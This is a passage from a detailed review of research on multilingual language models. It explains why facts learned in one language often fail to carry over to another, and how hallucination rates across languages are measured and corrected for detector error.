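where N_A and N_B are the numbers of times the model met the fact in each language. The cross-lingual equivalence score for carrying facts from B to A is then 100 × β_B ÷ β_A. At 100%, reading a fact in B is as useful for answering in A as reading it in A, and at 0% it is no use at all. The published scores average the two directions.

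In one English–Arabic run with questions in English, β was 0.00049 for English and 0.0000031 for Arabic. Reading a fact 1,000 times in English therefore raised accuracy by about 49 percentage points, compared with about 0.3 points for reading it 1,000 times in Arabic. The resulting score was 0.64%. The table gives the main results, including results for a remedy called word-wise translation.

| Languages | Parameters | Ordinary training | Word-wise translation |
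|---|---|---|---|
| English and Arabic | 360 million | 0.9% | 12.6% |
| English and Arabic | 7 billion | 5.9% | 12.5% |
| English and Russian | 360 million | 1.9% | 23.3% |
| Two copies of English | 360 million | −2.6% | – |
| Two copies of English | 7 billion | −1.5% | – |

The experiment with two copies of English tested which difference between languages matters. The copies had the same words and grammar, but every token in one had a separate counterpart in the other, so the model had no direct sign that the two belonged together. Facts did not carry over between the copies (the negative scores are noise around zero), even when the model read the same ordinary documents in both. Separate tokens are therefore enough to stop facts from carrying over, even when grammar, culture and amount of text are the same.

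Gaber and colleagues then made the copies partly share their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. The score was 8.6% when each pair of matching tokens had 20% of these numbers in common, and 82.7% when they had 50% in common. When matching tokens started with identical embeddings that training could then change, the score was 78.6%, so training made the copies diverge somewhat.

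Word-wise translation applies the same idea to real languages. Software replaces each Arabic word with an English one from a dictionary, keeping the Arabic word order and grammar, and the model trains on the result. For example, one sentence becomes "failed the languages the disjoint in sharing the knowledge". When several Arabic words share an English translation, the software adds a number to tell them apart, so it can turn the model's output back into Arabic.

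Shared meaning matters, and shared letters alone don't help. Writing Arabic in Latin letters without translating it gave a score of −0.3%, and shuffling the dictionary so that words no longer matched in meaning gave 3.0%. The jump at 50% sharing was specific to the two copies of English. When Arabic words shared half of their numbers with their English translations, the score was 1.7%, and it reached 9.6% at 90% sharing, so differences other than separate tokens evidently matter too.

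Word-wise translation would be hard to use for a language like Kashmiri. The researchers produced the Arabic dictionary, which has about 11 million entries, with a large language model that knows Arabic fairly well. The method increases the number of tokens in Arabic text by about 30%, and they have tested it on only two languages besides English, both of which have plenty of text.

These scores are also uncertain. Each comes from a single training run, and the 95% interval for the 0.9% score is −5.5% to 7.4%. The paper describes the rise from 0.9% to 12.6% as a fourteenfold gain, but that ratio means little when the starting value could be zero. The difference of 11.7 points is more certain, with an interval of 7.5 to 16.1.

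A bigger problem is that accuracy climbs steeply over the first few hundred readings and levels off near 1,000, rather than rising in a straight line. When Gaber and colleagues fitted a curve instead of a line, the score for English and Arabic fell from 12.6% to 0.49% with word-wise translation, and from 0.9% to 0.15% without it. With word-wise translation, 1,000 Arabic readings are therefore worth about 126 English ones on the straight-line estimate, but about five on the curved one. The researchers prefer the straight line because the curve, though it fits the data better, doesn't give a precise estimate of the score. The settings rank in mostly the same order either way. The study is therefore good evidence that separate tokens block the transfer of facts in pretraining and that merging them helps, but much weaker evidence of how much it helps.

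### Answers that vary from one attempt to the next

In a paper first posted in October 2025, Piratla and colleagues studied finished commercial models and came to a very different view. They argue that a model's most likely answer in a target language is usually still the one it would give in the source language, but with lower confidence.

In their account, the model has a score z for each possible answer, and a scale factor α controls how strongly it favours the highest score:

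probability of answer k = exp(α × z_k) ÷ sum of exp(α × z_j) over all answers j

If the error is unbiased, the scores are the same in both languages and only α is smaller in the target language. If the error is biased, the scores differ and another answer gets the highest score in the target language. The quantity to be estimated, π, is the share of examples where the error is unbiased.

Suppose a model asked in English gives the right answer 80% of the time and each of two wrong answers 10% of the time. If α is half as large in the target language, these figures become about 59%, 21% and 21%, so accuracy on single attempts is 21 points lower. The right answer is still the most common, so a majority vote over enough attempts would close the gap. If the error were biased and a wrong answer had 59%, voting would select that wrong answer even more often than single attempts do, so the effect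 of voting on accuracy can be used to distinguish the two kinds of error.

The main example is the question of when Kreeda Bharti, an Indian organisation, was established. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered 1992 in Hindi with high confidence. In other languages its answers varied but centred on about the right year. A model without access to the fact might be expected to guess much more widely.

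The example is less clear than it looks. Piratla and colleagues report that the model's answers averaged 1991.7 at the default setting, with a spread of 8.4 years, but that it always answered 1986 when they turned off the randomness in its choice of words, which they attribute to a side effect of the setting. Their formula requires the right year to be the most common answer, and an average close to the truth doesn't show that it was. A model that knew only that Kreeda Bharti was a fairly modern organisation might give similar answers.

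For the full test, the researchers collected ten answers to each question in each language from five models. On ECLeKTic, they converted the answers into vectors that represent meaning, averaged them for each language, and measured the distance between the averages. On a multiple-choice test that mixes languages within a question, they compared how often the model chose each option. The differences between languages shrank as the number of answers grew. Using all ten answers, the researchers estimated π at about 90% on ECLeKTic and 95% on the multiple-choice test.

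These are shares of all examples, including those the model got right in both languages, so they don't mean that 90% of errors are unbiased. On ECLeKTic, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 67.7% of the time in the source language and 58.9% in the target languages, a gap of 8.8 points. The 10% of examples that still differed after ten answers could in principle explain the whole gap. An example also counts as unbiased if the model is wrong in much the same way in both languages.

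Questions whose answer is a year give more direct evidence, because a script can mark them exactly. With ten answers per question, the remaining difference in accuracy between source and target was not statistically significant for three of the four models tested. But these questions make up only about 18% of ECLeKTic, or roughly 70 questions before translation, so the test could miss a moderate gap. The researchers also found that languages agree more when the model is confident in the source language, as their account predicts, but this agreement could equally arise because well-known facts appear in more languages.

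The paper's gain of up to 12 points comes from another method, which adds translations of the question to the prompt and asks for a single answer. It raised DeepSeek-R1's result on ECLeKTic from 23.7% to 35.8%, and with five added translations the Gemini and GPT-5 models gained between 3.5 and 5.1 points. Piratla and colleagues' name for this result is a transfer score, but it is the share of all questions that the model gets right in both languages, so it also rises when a model simply knows more.

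Added translations may reduce the variation in answers, but they also give the model several spellings of the key name, which would help if the fact were tied to one of them. The gain therefore doesn't show which cause is responsible. The method was also unreliable between Hebrew and Indonesian, which the paper treats as low-resource. Adding five translations lowered the result for four of six models on this pair, and GPT-5 fell from 46.6% to 31.0%. The translations came from the dataset, but a user would normally have to produce them.

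### Whether the two accounts conflict

The two studies seem to disagree about whether a fact learned in one language is available in another because they measure different things. The equivalence score measures how much a model learns from each reading in the other language. Piratla and colleagues measure how similar a finished model's answers are in two languages, however it learned them. Suppose reading a fact in Hindi makes the right answer only slightly more likely in Hebrew. The equivalence score would be low, but if the right answer was still the most common one in Hebrew, Piratla and colleagues would call the error unbiased. Weak transfer in training may be one reason answers vary so much.

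Real corpora also repeat facts across languages. Gaber and colleagues' training text did too, for many of the invented facts, but their formula separates the effect of readings in each language, so the equivalence score excludes the benefit of reading a fact in the target language. Since models learn a fact fastest in the first few hundred readings, even a few mentions in Hebrew could make up for poor transfer from Hindi. A commercial model may therefore have only a small gap even if little knowledge transferred between languages in training.

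Repetition doesn't explain everything, though. Piratla and colleagues describe a question about the Indian site of Pavagadh that a model answered correctly in almost every language, even though they found the name on the web only in Hindi, English and Korean. Guo and colleagues' models could also often answer questions in one language about facts they had learned in another, but guessing probably helped.

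Model size might be another reason for the difference, but the evidence is mixed. The English–Arabic score was 0.9% for the small model and 5.9% for the large one, while the score for the two copies of English stayed near zero at both sizes. Romanou and colleagues found that larger open models were more accurate on questions not tied to any region, but found no reliable sign that the gap between English and the original language narrowed. These results don't cover the largest commercial models, whose sizes are not public.

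Training after pretraining probably also helps. Gaber and colleagues tested models that had only been pretrained, whereas commercial models have also been trained to follow instructions and often to reason before answering. Reasoning raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's HAT score on ECLeKTic by about 21 points, so the model must be able to retrieve some facts in other languages even when they seem tied to one.

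Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, offer evidence that fits both accounts. They tested five reasoning models on ECLeKTic and on MultiLoKo, a set of locally relevant questions in 31 languages. After controlling for each model's ability, the source language and how well the model reads the target language, they found that accuracy was 12.1 points higher on one test and 13.3 points higher on the other when the source and target languages shared a script. Being in the same language family, or even being the same language, made no significant further difference.

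This agrees with the finding about separate tokens, because languages with the same script share many tokens, especially in names. The failure of Arabic written in Latin letters need not contradict this, because a name transliterated from English into Arabic and back usually ends up spelled differently, so it still wouldn't match the original.

Bandarkar and colleagues also gave three models the key name in its source-language form at the start of their reasoning. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.1 points when the scripts differed and 0.5 when they matched. For the largest Qwen3 model, the gain of 2.5 points closed over a third of the accuracy gap between different-script and same-script questions. This is less than the 60–70% in Piratla and colleagues' name test, but the two studies used different models and methods and measured different gaps. Both results suggest that models often fail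 to connect a name in one script with facts learned under the same name in another.

So the accounts conflict only in their strongest forms. Pretraining does not automatically make a fact available in every language, and finished commercial models can often recall more facts than a single answer suggests. Voting is most likely to help with a strong model in a well-covered language such as Hindi or Hebrew. A small model in a language with a rare script and few repeated facts is probably closer to the setup Gaber and colleagues created. Piratla and colleagues say their analysis may apply only to languages with enough training data. None of these studies tested fact recall in Kashmiri or Bambara, so someone working in those languages has to run the ten-attempt test.

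### What happens inside the model

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Researchers can partly follow how it forms an answer with a tool called the logit lens, which shows which word the model would produce if it stopped at a given layer. In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) used it on LLaMA2-7B and a smaller model, BLOOM-560M. When they asked LLaMA2 in Chinese for the capital of Canada, "Ottawa" appeared in English in the middle layers, but the correct answer was lost in the last step, and the model answered "Toronto" in Chinese.

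In both models, the internal states for the same question in different languages became similar in the middle layers and moved apart again near the end. LLaMA2's middle layers favoured English, which made up 89.7% of its training text. BLOOM's training text was only 31.3% English, and its middle layers showed a mixture of European languages. A preference for English in the middle layers therefore seems to depend on the training text.

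The share of errors that occur in the last step, putting the answer into the target language, depends on the task. *Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3.2-3B on 2,862 facts in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish. In 21.7% of the errors, the right English answer appeared in the middle layers but the model failed to turn it into the target language; in the other 78.3%, the English answer never appeared. The model got 56.1% of the answers right when asked only to translate them, compared with 21.3% when it had to recall them. So it could often translate a word that it failed to produce when answering a question.

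In *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025) found that failures came from the last step far more often. They had two 8-billion-parameter models translate single words from Spanish, Hindi or Telugu into 36 languages. They attributed a failure to the last step if the right meaning had appeared in an earlier layer in some other language. Such failures made up more than half of all failures in 65% of language pairs for Aya-23 and 78% for Llama-3.1, and they mattered most when the target language had little text. With Telugu as the source, Aya-23 often failed earlier, at identifying the word's meaning.

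The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. In word translation, the prompt already supplies the meaning, so the model has little to recall and most of what can go wrong is in writing the word. A factual question requires the model to find the answer first. Bafna and colleagues' method also tends to attribute failures to the final writing step, because it counts a correct answer at any earlier layer, in any of dozens of languages, as a success. The logit lens shows only what the model's vocabulary can express directly at a given layer, so an answer that doesn't appear may still be there in another form.

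Both kinds of failure are probably common when models answer factual questions in a low-resource language. Lu and colleagues studied only languages with plenty of text, and Bafna and colleagues studied low-resource languages but did not test factual questions. All the models in these three studies have 8 billion parameters or fewer, so current commercial models may behave differently.

### Why aligning languages may not help

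Alignment trains a model to bring its representations of matching sentences in different languages closer together, which seems natural if languages share an inner space. Gaber and colleagues tried this with English and Arabic during pretraining, but the best equivalence score was 2.5%, too close to the 0.9% without alignment to show any benefit.

Their two copies of English show one way similar representations can fail to help. The embeddings of the two copies had similar overall structures, and a simple mathematical transformation could match many tokens in one to their counterparts in the other. But in the model itself, matching tokens were hardly more alike than random ones, with an average similarity of 0.012 on a scale where 1 means identical. The model had in effect learned English twice, without connecting "celery" in one copy to "celery" in the other.

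Alignment can also bring languages' representations closer together without improving performance on the task. In *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Veitsman, Liu and Schütze (2026) aligned XLM-R, an older model with 270 million parameters, on four language pairs, three of which included Kazakh. They then trained it in English to label parts of speech or classify sentences, and tested it in nine other languages. Closer representations did not reliably predict better results.

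To find out why, they compared gradients, the directions in which each training goal would change the model's parameters. The gradients for alignment and for the task were often almost at right angles, so a step toward one goal did little for the other. The results also depended on how well the type of alignment matched the task. When they trained only the final layer for sentence classification, aligning whole sentences raised accuracy by 10 to 15 points, while aligning individual words lowered it by 6 to 20. These tasks don't involve recalling facts, so the study can't show directly why facts fail to carry over, but it gives a good reason to judge an alignment method by its effect on the answers rather than by how close the representations are.

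### Why a lost fact becomes an invention

When a model can't retrieve a fact in Bengali, it usually names a town rather than answering "I don't know", partly because it can still write Bengali and recognise what kind of answer the question needs. Fluency seems to transfer between languages more readily than facts. In Gaber and colleagues' study, adding Arabic text to a model's training improved its English perplexity (a measure of how well it predicts text, where lower is better) from 20.51 to 19.53, and adding Russian text improved it to 18.99. Yet almost none of the invented facts transferred. The improvement in predicting Arabic was very small, so this is only modest evidence about fluency in the weaker language.

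Training also makes the model more likely to guess when it can't retrieve a fact. In ordinary text, a phrase such as "the county seat is" is nearly always followed by the name of a town and hardly ever by a statement that the writer doesn't know. A model trained to predict such text will produce a plausible name whether or not it has retrieved the right one.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that later training and the usual tests make this worse by rewarding guesses. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores an average of 0.1 points by guessing and none by abstaining. If tests deducted one point for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 50% sure. Many multilingual tests don't let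 models abstain. Romanou and colleagues, for example, instruct models to reply with the letter of one of four options.

The incentive to guess is the same in every language, but guessing produces more errors in languages where the model is less sure of the facts. If a model is 80% sure of a fact in English and 20% sure in Bengali, it does best under the usual scoring by answering in both. Its Bengali answers will be wrong four times as often, though they may sound just as confident.

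## Measuring the hallucination rate and comparing languages

Researchers disagree about whether models hallucinate more in languages with less text. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) compared 30 languages and found no link between a language's hallucination rate and how much text it has. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (Thoresen and Smart, 2026) found rates several times higher in Icelandic than in English. On balance, the evidence favours higher rates in languages with little text, because the method used in the 30-language study adds enough error to hide a real difference. The size of the difference depends heavily on how researchers choose the questions, count hallucinations and correct for mistakes by the software that detects them.

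### Questions, references and what to count

A tester can ask the same questions in every language or take questions from each language's own sources. Translated questions keep the subject matter the same, but they often cover topics that matter mainly to English speakers. Questions based on Sindhi Wikipedia are probably closer to what Sindhi speakers would ask, but they may be easier or harder than questions based on Hebrew Wikipedia. Results also depend heavily on how well known the subjects are, since models answer more accurately about famous people than obscure ones. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) describes a way to build question sets with a controlled mix of popular and obscure subjects, which would make sets in different languages easier to compare.

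The tester also needs a reference text to check answers against. A claim that is true but missing from the reference usually counts as unsupported, so a model scores worse against a short article than against a long one. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* therefore reports three scores for each model, based on a single Wikipedia page, that page plus search results, and that page plus the pages it links to. Articles in small Wikipedias are often short, and this alone can raise the measured hallucination rate in a low-resource language.

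The hallucination rate can be the share of tokens, claims or whole answers that contain a hallucination. Suppose one claim in ten is false in both English and Swahili, but the model makes 15 claims per answer in English and 5 in Swahili. If errors occur independently, 79% of the English answers contain at least one false claim, compared with 41% of the Swahili ones. Counting by answer therefore makes the language with longer answers look worse, even though the share of false claims is the same in both.

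Abstentions also affect the measured hallucination rate. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, gives results for ECLeKTic, the test built from facts that appear in only one Wikipedia edition. The model answered 12.1% of the questions wrongly and said it was unsure on 55.2%. If it answered the rest correctly, 27% of the answers it gave were wrong. A comparison between languages needs the error rate both for all questions and for attempted questions, because a model may abstain much more often in one language than in another. The simplest way to provide both is to report the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately.

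Vague answers cause a similar problem but are harder to spot. Trivedi, Shaikh and Sharma (2026), in *So, How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate on Low-Resource Languages?*, asked models 99 questions in Burmese about the disease mpox. A classifier labelled each answer as agreeing with the reference, contradicting it or neutral, and the hallucination rate was the share of contradictions. With no examples in the prompt, SeaLLM, a regional model with only 1.5 billion parameters, had a rate of 5.05%, compared with 11.4% for Gemini 2.5. But 40–50% of SeaLLM's answers were very generic. An answer such as "see a doctor if you feel ill" contradicts nothing, so it lowers the rate without telling the user anything about mpox.

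### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

Checking tens of thousands of long answers by hand is too expensive, so most large studies use a hallucination detector, a classifier or procedure that flags probable hallucinations. Detectors make enough mistakes to distort the measured hallucination rate. Trivedi and colleagues had people check a classifier's labels on the answers to 50 Armenian questions. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model answering without supporting text, the classifier marked 11 true answers as contradicting the reference and 11 false ones as agreeing with it.

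Two numbers describe such mistakes. Recall is the share of hallucinated items that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of correct items that it flags. If h is the true hallucination rate, then

flagged rate = recall × h + false-positive rate × (1 − h)

Solving for h gives

h = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

Epidemiologists use this correction, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator after a 1978 paper, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) applies it in this form to language models that grade other models.

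Obaid ul Islam and colleagues used a different formula:

estimated rate = (precision × flagged tokens) ÷ (recall × all tokens)

Precision is the share of flagged tokens that really are hallucinated. Multiplying by it removes the false alarms, and dividing by recall adds back the hallucinations that the detector missed. This gives the right answer only if the precision is correct for the text in question, and precision depends on how common hallucinations are. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the relationship for medical tests, which in terms of hallucinations is

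precision = (recall × h) ÷ (recall × h + false-positive rate × (1 − h))

Suppose a detector has a recall of 0.75 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, and a tester measures its precision on text in which 30% of tokens are hallucinated. The detector flags 22.5% of all tokens correctly and 3.5% wrongly, so its precision is 22.5 ÷ 26 = 0.865. The tester then runs the detector on output from a model whose true hallucination rate is 8%. The detector flags 0.75 × 8% = 6% of tokens correctly and 0.05 × 92% = 4.6% wrongly, or 10.6% in total. The precision formula gives 0.865 × 10.6% ÷ 0.75 = 12.2%, about 1.5 times the true rate. This estimate is too high because the detector's precision on the model's output is only 6 ÷ 10.6 = 0.57, since correct tokens are more common there and produce more false alarms. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives the true rate, (10.6% − 5%) ÷ (0.75 − 0.05) = 8%.

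The table shows the results for the same detector at other true rates.

| True rate | Flagged | Precision formula | Rogan–Gladen formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 0% |
| 2% | 6.4% | 7.4% | 2% |
| 8% | 10.6% | 12.2% | 8% |
| 16% | 16.2% | 18.7% | 16% |
| 30% | 26.0% | 30.0% | 30% |

With the precision formula, even a model that never hallucinated would appear to have a rate of 5.8%. The formula also makes languages look more alike than they are. If a model hallucinated on 2% of tokens in English and 8% in Urdu, the estimates would be 7.4% and 12.2%, so the Urdu rate would appear to be about 1.7 times the English rate instead of four times.

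The Rogan–Gladen formula cannot be used if the detector flags correct and hallucinated items equally often, because it then divides by zero (*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*). If the detector flags hallucinated items only slightly more often than correct ones, small errors in the flagged rate cause large errors in the estimate. With a false-positive rate of 0.05, an error of one percentage point in the flagged rate changes the estimate by 1.4 points if recall is 0.75 and by 3.6 points if recall is 0.33. The estimate can also fall below zero, in which case some researchers report zero, as in *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity*.

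When hallucinations are fairly rare, the false-positive rate needs the most careful measurement. If the detector in the example had a false-positive rate of 5% but the tester believed it was 7%, the estimated hallucination rate would be 5.3% instead of 8%. Measuring a false-positive rate of 5% to within two percentage points takes about 450 items that people have labelled as correct. It takes more if the items are tokens, because tokens in the same answer tend to be right or wrong together.

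The published margin of error should include this uncertainty. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows one way to do this, in a study where GPT-5.4 judged whether two reviewers had made similar points about a scientific paper. The researchers measured GPT-5.4's error rates on 164 pairs of comments. They repeated the calculation 10,000 times, each time drawing a new random sample of the papers and new values for the error rates, and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Someone measuring hallucinations could do the same, resampling questions instead of papers.

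The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on labelled and unlabelled items. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that this assumption may fail when testers measure a judge's error rates on one model's answers and reuse them for another model's. The assumption is at least as likely to fail between languages, so a false-positive rate measured in English is weak evidence of the rate in Icelandic.

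A safer method is to have people label a random sample of the actual answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes an estimator called PPI++ that uses such a sample. In its simplest form, the estimate is the hallucination rate people found in the sample, plus the detector's flagged rate on all answers, minus its flagged rate on the sample. Suppose Kashmiri speakers find hallucinations in 12% of 200 answers, while the detector flags 15% of those 200 and 17% of all 5,000. The estimate is 12% + (17% − 15%) = 14%. This method doesn't require measuring recall or precision separately, but the tester has to label a new sample for each model and language.

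### The study of 30 languages

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues wanted to know how often models hallucinate in long answers to open questions. They chose random articles of at least 2,000 characters from each language's Wikipedia, leaving out those with little collaborative editing, and had GPT-4 write two questions about most of them. This produced 51,133 questions about 25,685 articles. In a manual check of questions in five languages, the article contained the answer 98% of the time.

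Eleven open models from six families, with about 2 to 9 billion parameters, answered the questions. A detector then checked each answer against the article text and flagged individual tokens as hallucinated. To train the detector, the researchers machine-translated an English collection of about 30,000 answers with inserted errors into all 30 languages.

To measure the detector's precision and recall, the researchers had GPT-4 write answers in each language and then insert errors, such as wrong names, invented events and unverifiable claims. GPT-4's record of these errors served as silver labels. Human annotators also labelled the texts in Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, all high-resource languages, to provide gold labels. The gold labels cost $4,581, about twice as much as the silver data for all 30 languages.

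Averaged over the languages, the models hallucinated on between 7% and 12% of tokens. Google's two Gemma models had the lowest rates, and the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 had the highest. Sindhi had the lowest rate of any language, at 5.83%, although its Wikipedia has only about 18,000 articles. Hebrew had the highest, at 16.81%. A language's rate did not correlate with its share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, or with the number of articles in its Wikipedia.

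The models wrote longer answers in the languages they handled better, so those answers contained more hallucinated tokens in total. The rate per token did not depend on length (r = −0.05). Smaller models generally had higher rates than larger ones, though the larger Gemma model had a slightly higher rate than the smaller one.

Models whose developers say they support more languages also hallucinated more (r = 0.88, p = 0.049). A correlation that strong with a p-value that close to 0.05 implies only about five data points. The models also differ in more than language coverage. Gemma officially supports only English and EuroLLM supports 35 languages, but they also have different developers and training data. Five data points aren't enough to tell whether broad coverage causes hallucination or Gemma is just a better model.

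### How far the 30-language estimates can be trusted

The lack of correlation with resources is more important, and it depends on how well the researchers corrected for the detector's errors in each language. On the silver data, the detector had a precision of 83% and a recall of 33% in Hebrew, and 82% and 69% in Sindhi. To produce the published rates, it must have flagged about 6.7% of the Hebrew tokens and 4.9% of the Sindhi ones. The correction widened this gap from under 2 points to 11, mainly because the formula divides by recall, which is much lower in Hebrew. If the detector finds real Hebrew errors more easily than the ones GPT-4 inserted, the published Hebrew rate is too high.

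The precision values are also likely too high for ordinary answers. GPT-4 inserted about 42,000 errors into roughly 9,000 short texts, or between four and five per text, so hallucinations were probably much more common in those texts than in the models' real answers. The worked example has the same mismatch, and there the formula overstated a rate of 8% as 12.2%.

Redoing the correction for Hebrew and Sindhi requires knowing the share of hallucinated tokens in the silver texts. If it was 20%, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives about 16% for Hebrew and 2% for Sindhi. If it was 30%, the formula gives about 12.5% for Hebrew and a negative rate for Sindhi. Sindhi's published 5.83% could therefore consist largely of false alarms. Estimates that change this much with one unknown number can't reliably rank 30 languages, and random errors of this kind tend to weaken any real correlation between hallucination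 rates and resources.

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues defend the silver labels by showing that hallucination rates based on silver and gold labels correlate closely (r = 0.83) in the five languages that have both. But some correlation is inevitable, because both sets of rates start from the same number of flagged tokens and differ only in the precision and recall applied. The choice of labels still affects how languages compare. With silver labels, Llama-3-8B had almost the same rate in German and Turkish (11.5% and 11.8%), but with gold labels the rates were 8.7% and 13.2%. Even for the gold labels, people checked errors that GPT-4 had inserted, not the tested models' own mistakes.

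The choice of languages may also have hidden a trend. The researchers left out Amharic, Aymara, Hausa and Tamil because GPT-4 and Gemini wrote them too badly to produce test data, and models probably hallucinate most in languages like these. Even in translation, where the source text leaves less room for invention, *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) reports that the output for many whole sets of medical conversations was entirely invented in very low-scoring languages such as Dinka and Kanuri.

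### Studies that found higher rates

Thoresen and Smart gave models a Wikipedia passage and a question whose answer appears word for word in the passage. They therefore measured faithfulness hallucinations, whereas Obaid ul Islam and colleagues tested what models could recall. For each language, GPT-5-mini rewrote correct answers to make them false but plausible, and Thoresen and Smart trained a small detector on the true and false versions. The table shows the percentage of tokens the detector flagged, followed by the percentage of answers with at least one flagged token.

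| Model | English | German | Danish | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 3 / 7 | 9 / 17 | 17 / 52 | 36 / 60 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1 / 2 | 3 / 4 | 8 / 12 | 17 / 26 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2 / 3 | 5 / 6 | 8 / 13 | 20 / 27 |
| Cogito-Qwen-32B | 1 / 1 | 5 / 6 | 7 / 9 | 18 / 18 |
| Cogito-Llama-70B | 2 / 3 | 5 / 6 | 7 / 8 | 15 / 19 |

The hallucination rate is much higher in Icelandic than in English for every model, whether counted by token or by answer. For the 70-billion-parameter model, it is 2% of tokens in English and 15% in Icelandic, and 3% of answers in English and 19% in Icelandic. The token and answer rates are close because the answers are presumably only a few words long, and the detector tended to flag either most of an answer or none of it.

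These flagged rates are uncorrected, and Thoresen and Smart warn that false positives may inflate them, especially in languages with less text. On their test data, the Danish detector was right about 90% of the time. If its mistakes were evenly divided between false positives and misses, it wrongly flagged about 9% of correct tokens, which is more than the 7% it flagged in the 70-billion-parameter model's answers. The test data may be harder than real answers, but the Danish rates for the larger models could still be mostly false positives.

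The Icelandic gap is harder to attribute to detector error. If the detector's recall was 0.8 and the true Icelandic rate was as low as 2%, it would have to flag about 14% of correct tokens to reach the 15% it reported. That is possible, but a false-positive rate of 5% to 10% is more plausible and would put the true Icelandic rate between about 7% and 13%. All five models did worse in Icelandic, but this is weaker evidence of a real gap than it seems, because the same detector evaluated them all.

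Thoresen and Smart also warn about tokenization, which splits words into more pieces in languages with less text. This raises the token rate only if the wrong words, which are often names, break into more pieces than other words do. Otherwise, correct and hallucinated tokens increase by the same proportion. The effect on the answer rate is more direct. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of tokens at random, it will flag about 5% of correct five-token answers and 10% of correct ten-token answers. Counting by word or by claim avoids this.

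An older study reached a similar result by a different method. Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi (2024), in *Multilingual hallucination gaps*, asked six models with 7 to 72 billion parameters for biographies of 485 well-known people in 19 languages. They scored the answers with FActScore, which uses a language model to split each answer into single claims and check each claim against a reference. The score is the share of claims that the reference supports, with a deduction for answers containing fewer than ten claims. The table gives the average score for each question language.

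| Languages, by amount of text | Supported by English Wikipedia | Supported by Wikipedia in the same language | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 71.8% | 70.3% | 82 |
| High, such as Spanish and Chinese | 69.3% | 58.5% | 73 |
| Medium, such as Hindi and Persian | 61.3% | 47.8% | 59 |
| Low, such as Tamil and Swahili | 47.6% | 44.4% | 34 |

The last column counts the claims checked against English Wikipedia. English answers contained more unsupported claims on average than answers in the low-resource group (about 23 versus 18) because they were much longer. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues found the same pattern in total errors. However, the share of unsupported claims in Chataigner and colleagues' results rose from 28% in English to 52% in the low-resource group.

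For the comparison with English Wikipedia, GPT-4 first translated the answers into English, so the checking model always worked in English. The checking model's weaknesses in Tamil therefore can't explain the gap, although translation errors might explain part of it. The checking was imperfect even in English. When Chataigner and colleagues checked English Wikipedia pages against themselves, the pages typically scored between 90% and 100%.

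The choice of reference text affects the score almost as much as the language does. Checking answers against the same-language Wikipedia instead of the English one lowered the medium group's score by 13.5 points, though the answers came from the same prompts. Much of that drop probably comes from missing details in the smaller Wikipedias and the checking model's weaker performance in those languages. The people in the test were mostly American and had pages in all 19 languages, so the results may not hold for people who are only known locally.

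### Indian and African languages

Results for Indian languages are similar but mix several kinds of error. *BHRAM-IL* (Terdalkar, Bhojani and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 open models on 10,265 questions in English, Hindi, Gujarati, Marathi and Odia. The models did best in English. Among the Indian languages, they usually did best in Hindi and worst in Odia. One set of questions contained false assumptions, such as "Who is the Prime Minister of Gujarat?" (Indian states have chief ministers). The average score on this set was 0.57 in English and about 0.38 in the Indian languages, so the models were more likely to accept a false premise in Hindi or Odia than in English.

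Terdalkar and colleagues count an answer in the wrong language as a "language hallucination", and these were common. GPT-OSS 120B, the most accurate model, answered 29% of the questions in the wrong language when the instructions were in English. Its overall score rose from 0.44 to 0.61 when the researchers corrected for language and accepted small differences in wording. So a large part of what looks like hallucination in this test comes from the language or wording of the answer. The remaining errors include mistakes in arithmetic and in ordering jumbled words, which most people would not call hallucinations.

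Weak measures can also give contradictory results for the same answers. *Investigating Hallucination in Conversations for Low Resource Languages* (Das, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) translated everyday conversations into Hindi, Farsi and Mandarin and compared models' replies with the original ones. It concluded that models hallucinate more in Hindi and Farsi than in Mandarin. But on one set of Hindi conversations, GPT-4o scored 99.9 out of 100 on one automatic measure of consistency and 8.1 on another. A conversation also has many acceptable next lines, so a reply that differs from the original isn't necessarily false. These scores are therefore poor evidence for either side of the dispute.

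For African languages, most of the evidence concerns accuracy. *Uhura* (2024) reports that models were more prone to false claims in low-resource African languages than in English. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) gives results for 14 African languages on seven tasks, and every model did better in English than it did on average in the African languages. Lower accuracy makes a higher hallucination rate likely, but accuracy scores don't measure that rate.

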